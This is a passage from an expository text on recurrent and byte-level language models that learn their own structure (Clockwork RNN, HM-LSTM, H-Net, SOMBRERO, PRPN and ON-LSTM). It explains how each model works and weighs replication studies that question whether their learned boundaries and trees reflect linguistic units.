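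The need for reanalysis seems more important. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond delay would require about 150 extra bits of surprisal, making the word some $10^{45}$ times less probable. No reasonable language model would lower a word's probability that much, so the mismatch with human readers is weak evidence about whether an RNNG uses its parse. Removing parses and measuring the change in surprisal gives better evidence that it does, because the intervention acts on the trained network itself.

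## Hierarchical multiscale LSTM and H-Net: learned segment boundaries

Tree-LSTMs and RNNGs receive text already divided into words, but a network that reads one letter at a time has to find the words itself. It can do this by placing boundaries in the sequence, so that a fast part of the network processes every letter and a slower part changes only at a boundary. Two levels of boundaries make a shallow tree, which ideally groups letters into words and words into phrases.

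### A fixed clock

The simplest slow part follows a timetable. Koutník, Greff and colleagues (2014), in *A Clockwork RNN*, divide the hidden state of a recurrent network into groups of units with periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Group $i$, with period $T_i$, follows the rule

$$h_i(t) = \begin{cases} \tanh\Big(\sum_{j:\,T_j \ge T_i} W_{ij}\, h_j(t-1) + V_i x_t\Big) & \text{if } t \bmod T_i = 0 \\ h_i(t-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

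At step 6, the Clockwork RNN updates the groups with periods 1 and 2, and the slower groups keep their old values. A group receives input from itself and from slower groups but not from faster ones, so rapid changes don't disturb the long-term memory. In a small test with recordings of 25 spoken words, the Clockwork RNN misclassified 16.8%, an LSTM 34.2% and a plain recurrent network 66.8%. ON-LSTM instead orders the units within a single layer, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model couples one slow state with one fast one.

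The timetable shows exactly when each group can change, but it is set without regard to the text. In *an essay quickly*, a group with period 4 updates at the *e* and *y* of *essay* and the *i* and *y* of *quickly*. The updates at the ends of these two words are coincidental, and the group doesn't update at the end of *an*.

In an older design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, from the early 1990s, the timing of the higher network's updates depends on the input rather than a fixed clock. According to Koutník and colleagues, the higher network receives an input only when the lower one fails to predict it, so it updates more often when the input is surprising.

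### UPDATE, COPY and FLUSH

In *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016) let the network learn when to update each layer. Their hierarchical multiscale LSTM (HM-LSTM) has three layers, and each layer except the top one has a boundary detector. The detector's output $z_t^\ell$ is 1 if layer $\ell$ treats letter $t$ as the end of a segment, and 0 otherwise. What happens to a layer's memory cell depends on the layer's own detector output at the previous letter and the detector output of the layer below at the current letter.

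| Operation | Own boundary at the previous letter? | Boundary below at this letter? | New memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUSH | yes | yes or no | $i \circ g$ |
| UPDATE | no | yes | $f \circ c_{\text{old}} + i \circ g$ |
| COPY | no | no | $c_{\text{old}}$ |

$c_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's memory cell after the previous letter, $g$ is the new candidate content, and $f$ and $i$ are the usual forget and input gates. UPDATE is an ordinary LSTM step, used when the layer below has just finished a segment. COPY leaves the layer's state unchanged while the layer below is still in the middle of a segment. FLUSH starts a new segment by dropping the old memory cell and using the state of the layer above as context. The bottom layer treats every letter as a finished segment, so it never copies.

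Suppose the first detector fires at every space and the second fires at the end of the phrase *an essay*. The network then reads the two words as follows:

| Letter | $z^1$ | $z^2$ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | COPY |
| n | 0 | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | COPY |
| space | 1 | 0 | UPDATE | UPDATE | COPY |
| e | 0 | 0 | FLUSH | COPY | COPY |
| s | 0 | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | COPY |
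| s | 0 | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | COPY |
| a | 0 | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | COPY |
| y | 0 | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | COPY |
| space | 1 | 1 | UPDATE | UPDATE | UPDATE |
| q (of *quickly*) | 0 | 0 | FLUSH | FLUSH | COPY |

By the second space, layer 2 has changed twice, once for each word, and layer 3 has changed once, for the phrase.

A detector that outputs only 0 or 1 has the same training problem as the Gumbel Tree-LSTM's choice of which words to merge, and Chung and colleagues also use the straight-through method to solve it. The detector computes a number $x$, applies the ramp function $\max(0, \min(1, (ax+1)/2))$, and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The gradient calculation ignores this threshold and uses the ramp's slope. With $a = 1$ and $x = 0.2$, the ramp gives 0.6, so the detector outputs 1, and the gradient is 0.5. Gradually raising $a$ during training brings the ramp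 closer to the 0-or-1 step, which reduces the mismatch between the two.

### Words, phrases and surprise

Chung and colleagues measured performance in bits per character, the average surprisal of the next character. On the Penn Treebank, their network scored 1.24, compared with 1.29 for an LSTM and 1.40 for a Clockwork RNN. A version with soft boundaries scored 1.27, so the all-or-nothing boundaries, which are easier to read, did not make the network's predictions worse.

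"Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks" says that the boundaries make the network's internal process "more interpretable". In one sense this is true by design, because the boundary values reveal which operation each layer performed. In a 270-character passage, layer 1 changed 270 times, layer 2 changed 56 times and layer 3 changed 9 times.

Chung and colleagues also suggest that the boundaries resemble linguistic units, although the network was trained without marked boundaries. In their figures, the first detector tends to fire at a space or just after one. The second produces segments such as *consumers may*, *want to move their telephones a* and *little closer to the tv set*. They consider these segments reasonable, but the boundary between the last two splits *a little closer*. The first detector also fires inside words, for example between *tele* and *phone*. Many endings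 can follow *tele*, so they suggest that the network's boundaries depend partly on surprise, much as in Schmidhuber's design.

This evidence is a few pictures, with no score against real word boundaries. The boundaries also don't fully control the flow of information. The output layer reads all three layers at every letter, and even a FLUSH keeps some past information, because the gates and candidate content still depend on the layer's previous hidden state.

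### Repeating the experiment

Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues pointed out this leak in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (2018), when they repeated the experiments with the original authors' code. They had to add parts that the original paper described but the code lacked, including layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to keep training stable, and a schedule for lowering the learning rate.

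Kádár and colleagues' HM-LSTM scored 1.27 on the Penn Treebank, close to the original result, and beat their LSTM, which scored 1.32. On Text8, a larger corpus drawn from Wikipedia, the original paper reported 1.29 for the HM-LSTM and 1.39 for the LSTM. Kádár and colleagues got 1.36 and 1.37, so nearly all of the advantage disappeared. They suggest the code's settings may have suited only the Penn Treebank.

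They then tested altered versions of the network on the Penn Treebank. In the table, "standard" means an HM-LSTM with layer normalisation, the schedule and the code's default ramp slope of 0.5 (equivalent to $a = 1$). The last two columns give the share of characters at which each detector fired.

| Network | Bits per character | Layer 1 boundaries | Layer 2 boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.27 | 42% | 9% |
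| No layer normalisation | 1.32 | 25% | 16% |
| No layer normalisation or schedule | 1.39 | 23% | 15% |
| Full COPY in the top layer, as in the paper | 1.29 | 41% | 25% |
| Slope 0.125 | 1.28 | 41% | 23% |
| Slope 0.25 | 1.27 | 31% | 21% |
| Slope 1.0 | 4.32 | 100% | 100% |
| No input from the layer above | 1.28 | 64% | 28% |
| Simpler output layer | 1.25 | 64% | 31% |
| Plain recurrent updates instead of LSTM updates | 1.40 | 0% | 100% |
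| LSTM | 1.32 | – | – |
| LSTM, simpler output layer | 1.26 | – | – |

Two simplifications improved performance. The first came from the code, which copied the top layer's memory cell but recomputed its hidden state. This worked slightly better than copying both. The second was a new output layer that applies a single learned transformation to all three layers' hidden states together, instead of giving each layer a learned weight before combining them. It produced the best result, 1.25 bits, but it helped the LSTM even more, so the hierarchy's lead shrank from 0.05 bits to 0.01, which may be only noise.

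Kádár and colleagues could not reproduce the word and phrase segments shown in the original figures, and they found no relationship between segmentation and performance. In the clearest example, networks with slopes of 0.5 and 0.25 both scored 1.27, but the first detector fired nearly five times as often as the second in one network and only one and a half times as often in the other. The best-scoring network placed a first-layer boundary at 64% of characters, so its segments averaged about 1.6 characters, too short to be words.

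They judged the segments from examples and boundary frequencies rather than scoring them against a list of words or morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), so a finer measure might find some relationship between the segments and these units. But the original pictures evidently show one of several segmentations that work about equally well, much as Gumbel Tree-LSTMs reach similar accuracy with different trees.

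### H-Net: boundaries instead of tokens

Learned boundaries have since returned as a possible replacement for tokenisation. Most language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that a separate algorithm compiles before training. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, which reads raw bytes (nearly every letter in English text is one byte) and learns to group them into chunks.

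A small encoder first computes a vector $\hat{x}_t$ for each byte, using the bytes up to that point. H-Net then compares neighbouring vectors to find the boundaries:

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(W_q\hat{x}_t,\; W_k\hat{x}_{t-1})\big).$$

The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A similarity of 0.8 gives a boundary probability of 0.1, while −0.4 gives 0.7. H-Net places a boundary wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5, and always at the first byte. The idea is that the vectors should change most where the context changes.

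Chunking keeps only the vectors at the boundaries. A large main network, usually a Transformer, processes this shorter sequence. Dechunking repeats each output of the main network until the next boundary, and a small decoder then predicts the next byte at every position. If *an essay* has boundaries at the first *a* and the space, the main network receives two vectors, and its output for the space helps predict all five letters of *essay*. The decoder also receives the encoder's vectors directly, so information about individual letters can bypass the main network.

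To make the boundaries trainable, H-Net smooths the main network's outputs before repeating them. If $\hat{z}_j$ is the output for chunk $j$ and $P_j$ is the probability of the boundary that started it, the smoothed output is

$$\bar{z}_j = P_j\hat{z}_j + (1 - P_j)\bar{z}_{j-1}.$$

A boundary with probability 1 keeps none of the previous chunk's content, while one with probability 0.5 keeps half. A picture of the boundary positions alone doesn't show this difference.

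Without further pressure, the network might put a boundary at every byte or at almost none. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\big),$$

where $F$ is the share of bytes with a boundary, $G$ is the average boundary probability and $N$ is the target number of bytes per chunk. When $F$ and $G$ are equal, the penalty is smallest, at 1, if both are $1/N$. With $N = 6$, a boundary at every byte gives a penalty of 6. In practice, this target produced chunks of about 4.8 bytes. The target affects how the chunks should be interpreted, because splitting English at spaces and similar characters gives an average of 6 bytes. The network chooses where to put the boundaries, but people chose roughly how many there should be.

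An H-Net's main network can itself be an H-Net, which gives two levels of chunks. Hwang and colleagues compared these networks with a tokenised Transformer, using the same training text and about the same amount of computation per byte. They also trained H-Nets that place boundaries by a fixed rule, either every six bytes or at every space or similar character. The table shows results at the larger of two scales, except for the six-byte rule, which they tested only at the smaller one. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

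| Network | Scale | Bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenised Transformer | smaller | 0.756 | 53.3 |
| H-Net, every six bytes | smaller | 0.780 | 51.6 |
| Tokenised Transformer | larger | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, spaces | larger | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, learned, one level | larger | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, learned, two levels | larger | 0.715 | 58.2 |

A rule that ignores the content of the text does clearly worse here, unlike the trivial trees in Shi and colleagues' experiments. But in English, one level of learned boundaries is no better than splitting at spaces. Learning has a clearer benefit in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The two-level H-Net scored 0.703 bits per byte in Chinese, compared with 0.740 for the tokenised Transformer and 0.748 for the space rule. On computer code, the two-level H-Net (0.3161) and the space rule (0.3163) nearly tied, and both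 beat the Transformer (0.3376). H-Net is also more robust to typing errors and odd capitalisation.

### Linguistic units or hard predictions?

Hwang and colleagues say that H-Net discovers "semantically coherent units". In their figures, the one-level network puts most boundaries at spaces, and the second level of the two-level network forms chunks like *the backbone* and *such as*. When they removed the spaces from the text, H-Net still often separated the words. However, the first level of the two-level network also puts boundaries at the first few letters of a word. They attribute this to predictability, since the rest of the word is easy to guess once those letters are known.

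Word boundaries and hard predictions often coincide, since the first letter of a word is usually harder to predict than the last. *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by measuring the surprisal of the byte after each boundary, the first prediction to benefit from the main network's new output. Its score $B$ is the average surprisal of these bytes divided by the average over all bytes, so it equals 1 when boundaries are unrelated to difficulty.

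Neitemeier and colleagues trained an H-Net with about a billion parameters on English, German, code and mathematics, and it scored only 1.19. About a fifth of the bytes were boundaries, and the bytes that followed them accounted for only about 24% of the total surprisal. The network tended to put a boundary on the first letter of a word instead of on the space before it, so the extra computation came too late for the first letter and went to the second. Hwang and colleagues' one-level H-Net mostly put boundaries on the space. The difference may come from the training text or from the much heavier weight that Neitemeier and colleagues gave to the chunk-length penalty. In a picture of the boundaries, both networks appear to have found the words, but they apply the extra computation to different letters.

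SOMBRERO, the modified network, applies the smoothing to every byte instead of every chunk and adds a small penalty, $(1 - P_{t+1} - p_t)^2$. $P_{t+1}$ is the network's probability for the correct next byte, so the penalty favours boundaries before bytes that the network predicts badly. $B$ rose to 3.04, and bits per byte fell from 0.670 to 0.657. Most of both changes came from the smoothing.

At three times the computation per byte, however, SOMBRERO and H-Net performed almost identically, with 0.613 bits per byte each, even though $B$ was 3.1 for SOMBRERO and 2.0 for H-Net. Boundaries at hard bytes therefore don't always improve predictions. Another weakness of the score is that it uses the network's surprisal after the main network has contributed to the prediction, so $B$ falls if the extra computation makes a hard byte easy.

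SOMBRERO's boundaries depend on how predictable a sequence is, even when it contains no words. When the digits 1 to 9 repeat, it soon stops placing boundaries inside the pattern, except around a missing digit. But extra computation doesn't always help where prediction is hard. In a sequence such as *1C2D1C3F*, each number determines the next letter, but nothing determines the next number. Both networks use extra computation on the numbers, even though it can't help predict them.

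Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, prefer chunks that match words. In their example, an ordinary H-Net splits *checking* into *ch* and *ecking*, puts *the* in the same chunk as *ecking*, and spreads *model* over three chunks. When they raised the target chunk length gradually during training, the network kept *checking* and *model* whole. But bits per byte improved only from 0.766 to 0.760, and average accuracy from 51.1% to 51.7%. One example can't show how often either network splits words. Ending a chunk after *ch* also isn't necessarily a mistake, since *ch* could begin *change*, *children* or *choose*.

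*H-Net++* (2025) compares learned boundaries with linguistic units more systematically, using human-checked morpheme boundaries in Persian. The original H-Net's boundaries had an F1 of 68.4, and the modified network's had 73.8. Both networks find much of the structure of Persian words, but a good share of their boundaries differ from the linguistic ones.

The evidence suggests that a boundary is mainly a decision about where to use computation, and that it often falls near the edge of a word because predictions tend to be hard there. It is less clear how much a trained network depends on its particular boundaries, because the comparisons with fixed rules train a new network for each rule. A more direct test would be to move every boundary in a trained H-Net by one byte and measure how much its predictions change. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, hypothesises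 that a byte-level model's predictions and its boundaries can be changed almost independently, and proposes two experiments to test this. If that is right, two models could have the same abilities but very different boundaries, and the boundaries would explain little about what either model has learned.

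## ON-LSTM: a recurrent cell with ordered neurons

The hierarchical multiscale LSTM has one level of segments per layer, so the number of layers fixes the depth of its hierarchy in advance, but phrases in sentences nest to varying depths. ON-LSTM ("ordered neurons LSTM") instead puts the hierarchy inside the memory of a single layer. Its memory cells have a fixed order, from those the network clears often to those it clears rarely, and at each word the network computes how far along this order to clear. Shen and colleagues use these values to build a parse tree, although they train the network only to predict the next word.

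### PRPN and syntactic distance

The idea grew out of an earlier network by the same lead author, the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), which Shen, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017). PRPN describes a tree by giving each pair of neighbouring words a number, called their syntactic distance. *An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing* (2019) defines this as the height of the two words' common ancestor in the tree. In ((Write (an essay)) quickly), the distance is 2 between *Write* and *an*, 1 between *an* and *essay*, and 3 between *essay* and *quickly*. Splitting the sentence at the largest distance, then splitting each part at its own largest distance, recovers the tree. Only the ranking matters, so distances of 20, 5 and 70 describe the same tree.

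Distances are easier to train than the shift and reduce choices of RL-SPINN because they vary continuously, so the network can learn them by gradient descent.

In PRPN, a small convolutional network computes the distance $d_t$ between word $t$ and the word before it, using only word $t$ and a few words to its left. The distances then limit how far back the network can look:

$$\alpha_j^t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(-1, \min(1, \tau(d_t - d_j))) + 1\big), \qquad g_i^t = \prod_{j=i+1}^{t-1} \alpha_j^t.$$

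The gate $g_i^t$ scales the attention from word $t$ to an earlier word $i$, and the constant $\tau$ is set to 10. If any word between them has a clearly larger distance than word $t$, the intervening word's $\alpha$ is 0 and the gate closes. With the distances above, *essay* has a distance of 1 and *an* has 2, so *essay* can attend to *an* but not to *Write*. *Quickly* has a distance of 3, larger than both of those, so it can attend to all three earlier words.

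On the Penn Treebank, PRPN had a perplexity of 62.0, compared with 65.8 for Shen and colleagues' two-layer LSTM. When they replaced PRPN's parsing network with ordinary attention, perplexity rose to 64.4. A learned limit on attention therefore helps prediction, although this ablation doesn't show that the limit has to follow phrases. On sentences of ten words or fewer, PRPN's trees had an F1 of 70.0, compared with 61.7 for right-branching trees.

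Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, found that this parsing score was hard to trust. The original researchers had tuned and even trained the parsing version of PRPN on what was effectively the test set, though the training didn't use the trees. They had also used a different configuration for language modelling. Htut and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate training and test data and confirmed the result. The language-modelling configuration, which nobody had tuned for parsing, averaged 70.5 on the short sentences. On the *Wall Street Journal* test set, which has sentences of all lengths, it averaged 37.4, compared with 19.0 for the Gumbel Tree-LSTM and 13.2 for RL-SPINN.

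Htut and colleagues call PRPN the first clear success at learning trees with a neural network that has no parses to learn from. How clear the success is depends on which score for right-branching trees it is compared with. Htut and colleagues give those trees 16.5 on that test set, while the ON-LSTM paper repeats PRPN's 37.4 but gives right-branching trees 39.8. By the ON-LSTM paper's baseline, PRPN beats right-branching trees on short sentences but not on longer ones. PRPN at least does more than always branch right. On MultiNLI, its trees had an F1 of 45.7 against a parser's trees and only 26.9 against right-branching trees.

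### Cumax and the two master gates

ON-LSTM builds the hierarchy into the gates of an LSTM, so unlike PRPN, it needs no separate parsing network or store of past states to attend to.

In *Write an essay quickly*, the word *essay* belongs to three nested phrases: *an essay*, *Write an essay* and the whole sentence. Suppose the network stores each phrase in a different group of memory cells. When *quickly* arrives, the two smaller phrases are over and the network can clear their cells, but it must keep the cells for the sentence. Because a phrase can't end before the phrases inside it, the network should never clear a phrase's cells without also clearing the cells for the phrases inside it.

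ON-LSTM enforces this with a function called cumax, the cumulative sum of a softmax:

$$\mathrm{cumax}(z)_k = \sum_{j \le k} \mathrm{softmax}(z)_j.$$

With four cells, a softmax of (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) gives a gate of (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0). Each softmax value is the probability that the corresponding cell is the first one to keep. The gate is the cumulative sum of these values, so it gives the probability of keeping each cell and never decreases from one cell to the next. Here the network mostly clears cells 1 and 2 and keeps cells 3 and 4.

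Two master gates use this function:

$$\tilde{f}_t = \mathrm{cumax}(u_t), \qquad \tilde{i}_t = 1 - \mathrm{cumax}(v_t).$$

The network computes the vectors $u_t$ and $v_t$, like the ordinary gates, from the current word and the previous hidden state, using separate weights for each.

The master forget gate $\tilde{f}_t$ rises from 0 towards 1 along the cells, and the master input gate $\tilde{i}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0. Low-numbered cells therefore lose their contents first and hold short-lived information about small phrases, while high-numbered cells hold long-lived information about large ones. (The paper's abstract describes the order in the opposite direction from its equations.)

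The master gates work together with the ordinary forget and input gates, $f_t$ and $i_t$:

$$\omega_t = \tilde{f}_t \circ \tilde{i}_t$$
$$\hat{f}_t = f_t \circ \omega_t + (\tilde{f}_t - \omega_t)$$
$$\hat{i}_t = i_t \circ \omega_t + (\tilde{i}_t - \omega_t).$$

The combined gates $\hat{f}_t$ and $\hat{i}_t$ then take the place of $f_t$ and $i_t$ in the usual LSTM update of the cell state.

The update is easiest to follow when the master gates contain only 0s and 1s, for example $\tilde{f}_t = (0, 0, 1, 1)$ and $\tilde{i}_t = (1, 1, 1, 0)$. The network erases cells 1 and 2 and fills them with new content, because the phrases they held have ended. It leaves cell 4 unchanged. At cell 3 both master gates are 1, so the overlap $\omega_t$ is 1 and the cell behaves like one in an ordinary LSTM. Cells in the overlap are meant to hold phrases that began earlier and continue with the new word.

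In practice the gates take values between 0 and 1. The next table uses the master forget gate computed from the softmax above, a made-up master input gate, and a value of 0.5 for every ordinary gate.

| Cell | Master forget | Master input | Overlap | Old content kept | New content written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
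| 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the cells would change ON-LSTM's output, unlike an ordinary LSTM's, because each master gate value depends on the softmax values before it. The order is fairly coarse, because Shen and colleagues save parameters by having every ten neighbouring cells share one master gate value. A layer of 1,150 cells therefore has only 115 positions in the order.

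### Splitting where the network forgets most

To get a tree from a trained network, Shen and colleagues give each word a score for how much the network forgets on reading it. With $D_m$ positions in the order, the score is

$$\hat{d}_t = D_m - \sum_{k=1}^{D_m} \tilde{f}_{tk}.$$

For the gate (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0), the score is 4 − 2.3 = 1.7, so the master gate clears the equivalent of 1.7 of the 4 cells. A high score suggests that a large phrase has just ended.

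The parser finds the word with the highest score, splits the sentence before it, and then separates that word from whatever follows it. It repeats this on every part with more than one word. Suppose *Write*, *an*, *essay* and *quickly* have scores of 0.9, 1.1, 0.6 and 2.4. The first split comes before *quickly*. In *Write an essay*, *an* has the highest score, so the parser splits off *Write* and keeps *an essay* together, which produces the textbook tree.

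### Perplexity, trees and agreement

On the Penn Treebank, a three-layer ON-LSTM reached a test perplexity of 56.17, compared with 57.3 for a strong LSTM that had the same number of layers and cells and slightly fewer parameters. Each ON-LSTM layer has its own master gates, so each layer produces a separate tree for every sentence. The F1 scores are averages over five training runs.

| Trees | All lengths | Ten words or fewer |
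|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 20.0 | 35.2 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 47.7 | 65.1 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 36.6 | 54.0 |
| Right-branching | 39.8 | 56.6 |
| Random | 18.4 | 31.7 |

Layer 2 clearly beats right-branching trees, while layer 1 is hardly better than random. Shen and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers concentrate on local information because the first is next to the input words and the last is next to the predictions. That may be right, but nothing in the network's design marks layer 2 as the syntactic one, so a treebank is needed to find out which of the three trees to read.

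The grammar tests compared a two-layer ON-LSTM with a two-layer LSTM, both trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. The tests use minimal pairs, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | ON-LSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, simple sentence | 99% | 100% |
| Verb agreement inside an object relative clause | 84% | 88% |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 67% | 68% |
| Verb agreement across a subject relative clause | 66% | 60% |
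| Verb agreement across an object relative clause | 57% | 52% |
| *Himself*, *themselves* and so on, simple sentence | 89% | 82% |
| *Himself*, *themselves* and so on, across a relative clause | 57% | 58% |

The ON-LSTM did better than the standard LSTM at subject-verb agreement when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb, where cells that keep their contents for longer should help. But it scored only a few points above chance on the hardest of these tests, and it was slightly worse on all five tests of short-distance agreement. On tests of words such as *ever*, both networks' scores varied so much between settings that they are hard to interpret.

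On the artificial logical language used to test Tree-LSTMs, both networks were nearly perfect on short expressions, but the ON-LSTM's lead grew as expressions became longer than any in training.

### An ordinary LSTM, read the same way

The F1 of 47.7 made ON-LSTM look as if it had discovered grammar. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, checked whether the ordered cells were responsible for this score. They added up the forget gate values of an ordinary two-layer LSTM at each word to measure how much it was forgetting, then gave these sums to the same parser.

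| Gates | Variant of the parser | All lengths | Ten words or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | right | 47.7 | 65.1 |
| LSTM, layer 1 | right | 43.7 | 58.4 |
| LSTM, layer 2 | right | 45.1 | 58.4 |
| LSTM, both layers | right | 47.0 | 60.1 |
| LSTM, layer 1 | left | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| LSTM, layer 2 | left | 35.1 | 47.4 |
| LSTM, both layers | left | 33.8 | 46.3 |

Shen and colleagues used the "right" variant as their parser. On sentences of all lengths, the ordinary LSTM scored 47.0. The 0.7-point difference between it and the ON-LSTM is smaller than the standard deviation between ON-LSTM runs, which was 1.5. The ON-LSTM kept a five-point lead on short sentences. The LSTM was also the better language model, with a test perplexity of 54.6 and about the same number of parameters.

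So ordering the cells is not necessary for trees of this quality. An ordinary LSTM also tends to forget more at some words than at others, and the parser turns that pattern into trees that match the treebank about as well. The ordinary LSTM also has a practical advantage, since the forget gates of both layers can be added together, which removes the need to choose a layer.

### Trees the parser cannot build

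Dyer and colleagues then examined the parser itself. It can't build the tree ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)), whatever the scores are:

```
              .
          /       \
       .             .
     /   \         /   \
  some   trees    .     leftwards
                /   \
            grow    branches
```

The parser separates *trees* from *grow* in the first split only if *grow* has the highest score of the five words. *Grow* then also has the highest score in *grow branches leftwards*, so the next split separates it from the phrase *branches leftwards*. *Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches* (2023) likewise notes that the parser makes this second split regardless of the next word's distance. In bracket notation that leaves single words unbracketed, the parser can never produce the sequence ")((".

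Five words have 14 possible binary trees, and the parser can reach 13 of them. The number of reachable trees for $n$ words, starting from $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, is

$$a_n = 2a_{n-1} + \sum_{k=3}^{n-1} a_{k-1}\, a_{n-k}.$$

The first term counts the trees that split off the first or the last word. The sum counts those with a split before some word $k$ in the middle, where word $k$ stands alone and the $k-1$ words before it and the $n-k$ words after it each form a reachable tree. The paper starts the sum at $k = 2$, which counts some trees twice and would give three trees for three words when only two exist. For ten words, the formula gives 2,327 of the 4,862 possible trees, or 48%. The share shrinks towards zero as sentences get longer.

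The reachable trees are also not equally likely. With three words and random scores, the parser builds the right-branching tree if either the first or the second word has the highest score, and the left-branching tree only if the third does. Right-branching is therefore twice as likely. In longer sentences, a phrase at the right edge is also twice as likely as one of the same length at the left edge. English branches mostly to the right, so this bias raises the parser's evaluation score.

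Dyer and colleagues estimated how much the parser's bias toward right-branching trees raises F1 when the scores are random. On the *Wall Street Journal* test set, they estimated an F1 of 19.9 for the right variant, which puts the highest-scoring word at the start of the right-hand part, and 16.8 for the left variant, which puts it at the end of the left-hand part. Unbiased random trees would get 18.3. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias by reversing the word order of every English sentence, which makes English left-branching, and comparing parsing results on the two versions. With random scores, Shen and colleagues' parser did 3.22 points better on normal English, close to the 3.1-point gap between Dyer and colleagues' two variants.

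Three points are far too few to explain an F1 of 47. The bias also doesn't fully explain why the LSTM fell from 47.0 to 33.8 with the left variant, because that variant moves each split one word to the right as well. If the network forgets when it reads the first word of a new phrase, splitting after that word puts the word in the wrong phrase. The real gates, ordered or not, must therefore contain much information that random scores lack.

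That information might still be shallow. If the scores fell steadily from the first word to the last, the parser would split off the first word every time and produce right-branching trees, which score 39.8. Gates that combine this trend with extra forgetting at a few common words, such as prepositions, might score a little higher without tracking phrases in general. Testing on reversed English or on a left-branching language would help distinguish these possibilities.

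Li and colleagues ran a related test on an LSTM, using its hidden states instead of its gates and a parser with no measurable bias. The LSTM's trees scored 28.7 on English and 26.2 on reversed English, while trees built from random scores got about 18 on both, so an ordinary LSTM does encode some phrase structure in either direction. But its English trees match the treebank less well than the trivial rule of always branching right, which scored 35.8 on the same test.

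The parser's bias can be avoided by scoring the gaps between words, as in the original definition of syntactic distance. Dyer and colleagues point out that this makes every tree reachable, because a gap disappears once the parser has split there. Shen (2022), in *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods*, gives a gap-based algorithm but still describes ON-LSTM's trees in terms of the word-based one. Gaps are hard to score in a recurrent network because each forget gate belongs to a word, and no other quantity obviously belongs to a gap.

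### Deciding before the sentence is over

The network computes its gates from left to right, which would be a problem even for a perfect parser. Li and Risteski (2021), in *The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing*, use the sentences *I drink coffee with milk* and *I drink coffee with friends*, which differ only in their last word. The phrase *with milk* attaches to *coffee*, while *with friends* attaches to *drink coffee*.

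The two sentences are identical up to *with*, so an ON-LSTM must give *I*, *drink*, *coffee* and *with* the same scores in both. Once the parser has split off *I*, the second tree requires *with* to have the highest score among the remaining words, while the first requires *drink* or *coffee* to have it. Only the score of the last word can differ, and changing it can't satisfy both conditions, so the parser will get at least one of the trees wrong.

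Li and Risteski extend this into a proof. In their artificial grammar, every sentence starts with the same words, and only the last word determines which of $m$ trees is correct. A left-to-right parser can do no better than guess, so its chance of finding the right tree approaches zero as $m$ grows. If the gates could depend on the whole sentence, they could encode any tree. StructFormer, a descendant of PRPN, accordingly uses words on both sides to compute its distances.

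This limits what we can learn from the gates more than what the network can represent. By the end of *I drink coffee with milk*, the hidden state may well reflect the right analysis, but the gate values from earlier words can't change to match it. A tree read from the gates therefore reflects the network's provisional analysis at each word, which for some sentences is bound to differ from the final interpretation.

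### Whether the order itself helps

ON-LSTM's better perplexity might come from the starting values of its gates. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019) offer this explanation in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, and it is simpler than the explanation that an order among the cells suits language. A cell with a constant forget gate $f$ retains its content for roughly $1/(1-f)$ steps, which is 10 steps for a gate of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. In a typical LSTM, nearly all the gates start training at about 0.73, so nearly all the cells start with a memory of about four words. Cumax gates start spread between 0 and 1, so some cells have a long memory from the beginning.

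Gu and colleagues gave an ordinary LSTM the same spread of starting values without ordering its cells. They also tested a "refine gate", which helps a forget gate reach values very close to 0 or 1. All the networks in the table used the settings of an existing LSTM for WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Gates | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 35.8 |
| ON-LSTM | 34.7 |
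| Unordered, spread-out starting values | 34.9 |
| Unordered, spread-out starting values and refine gate | 34.6 |

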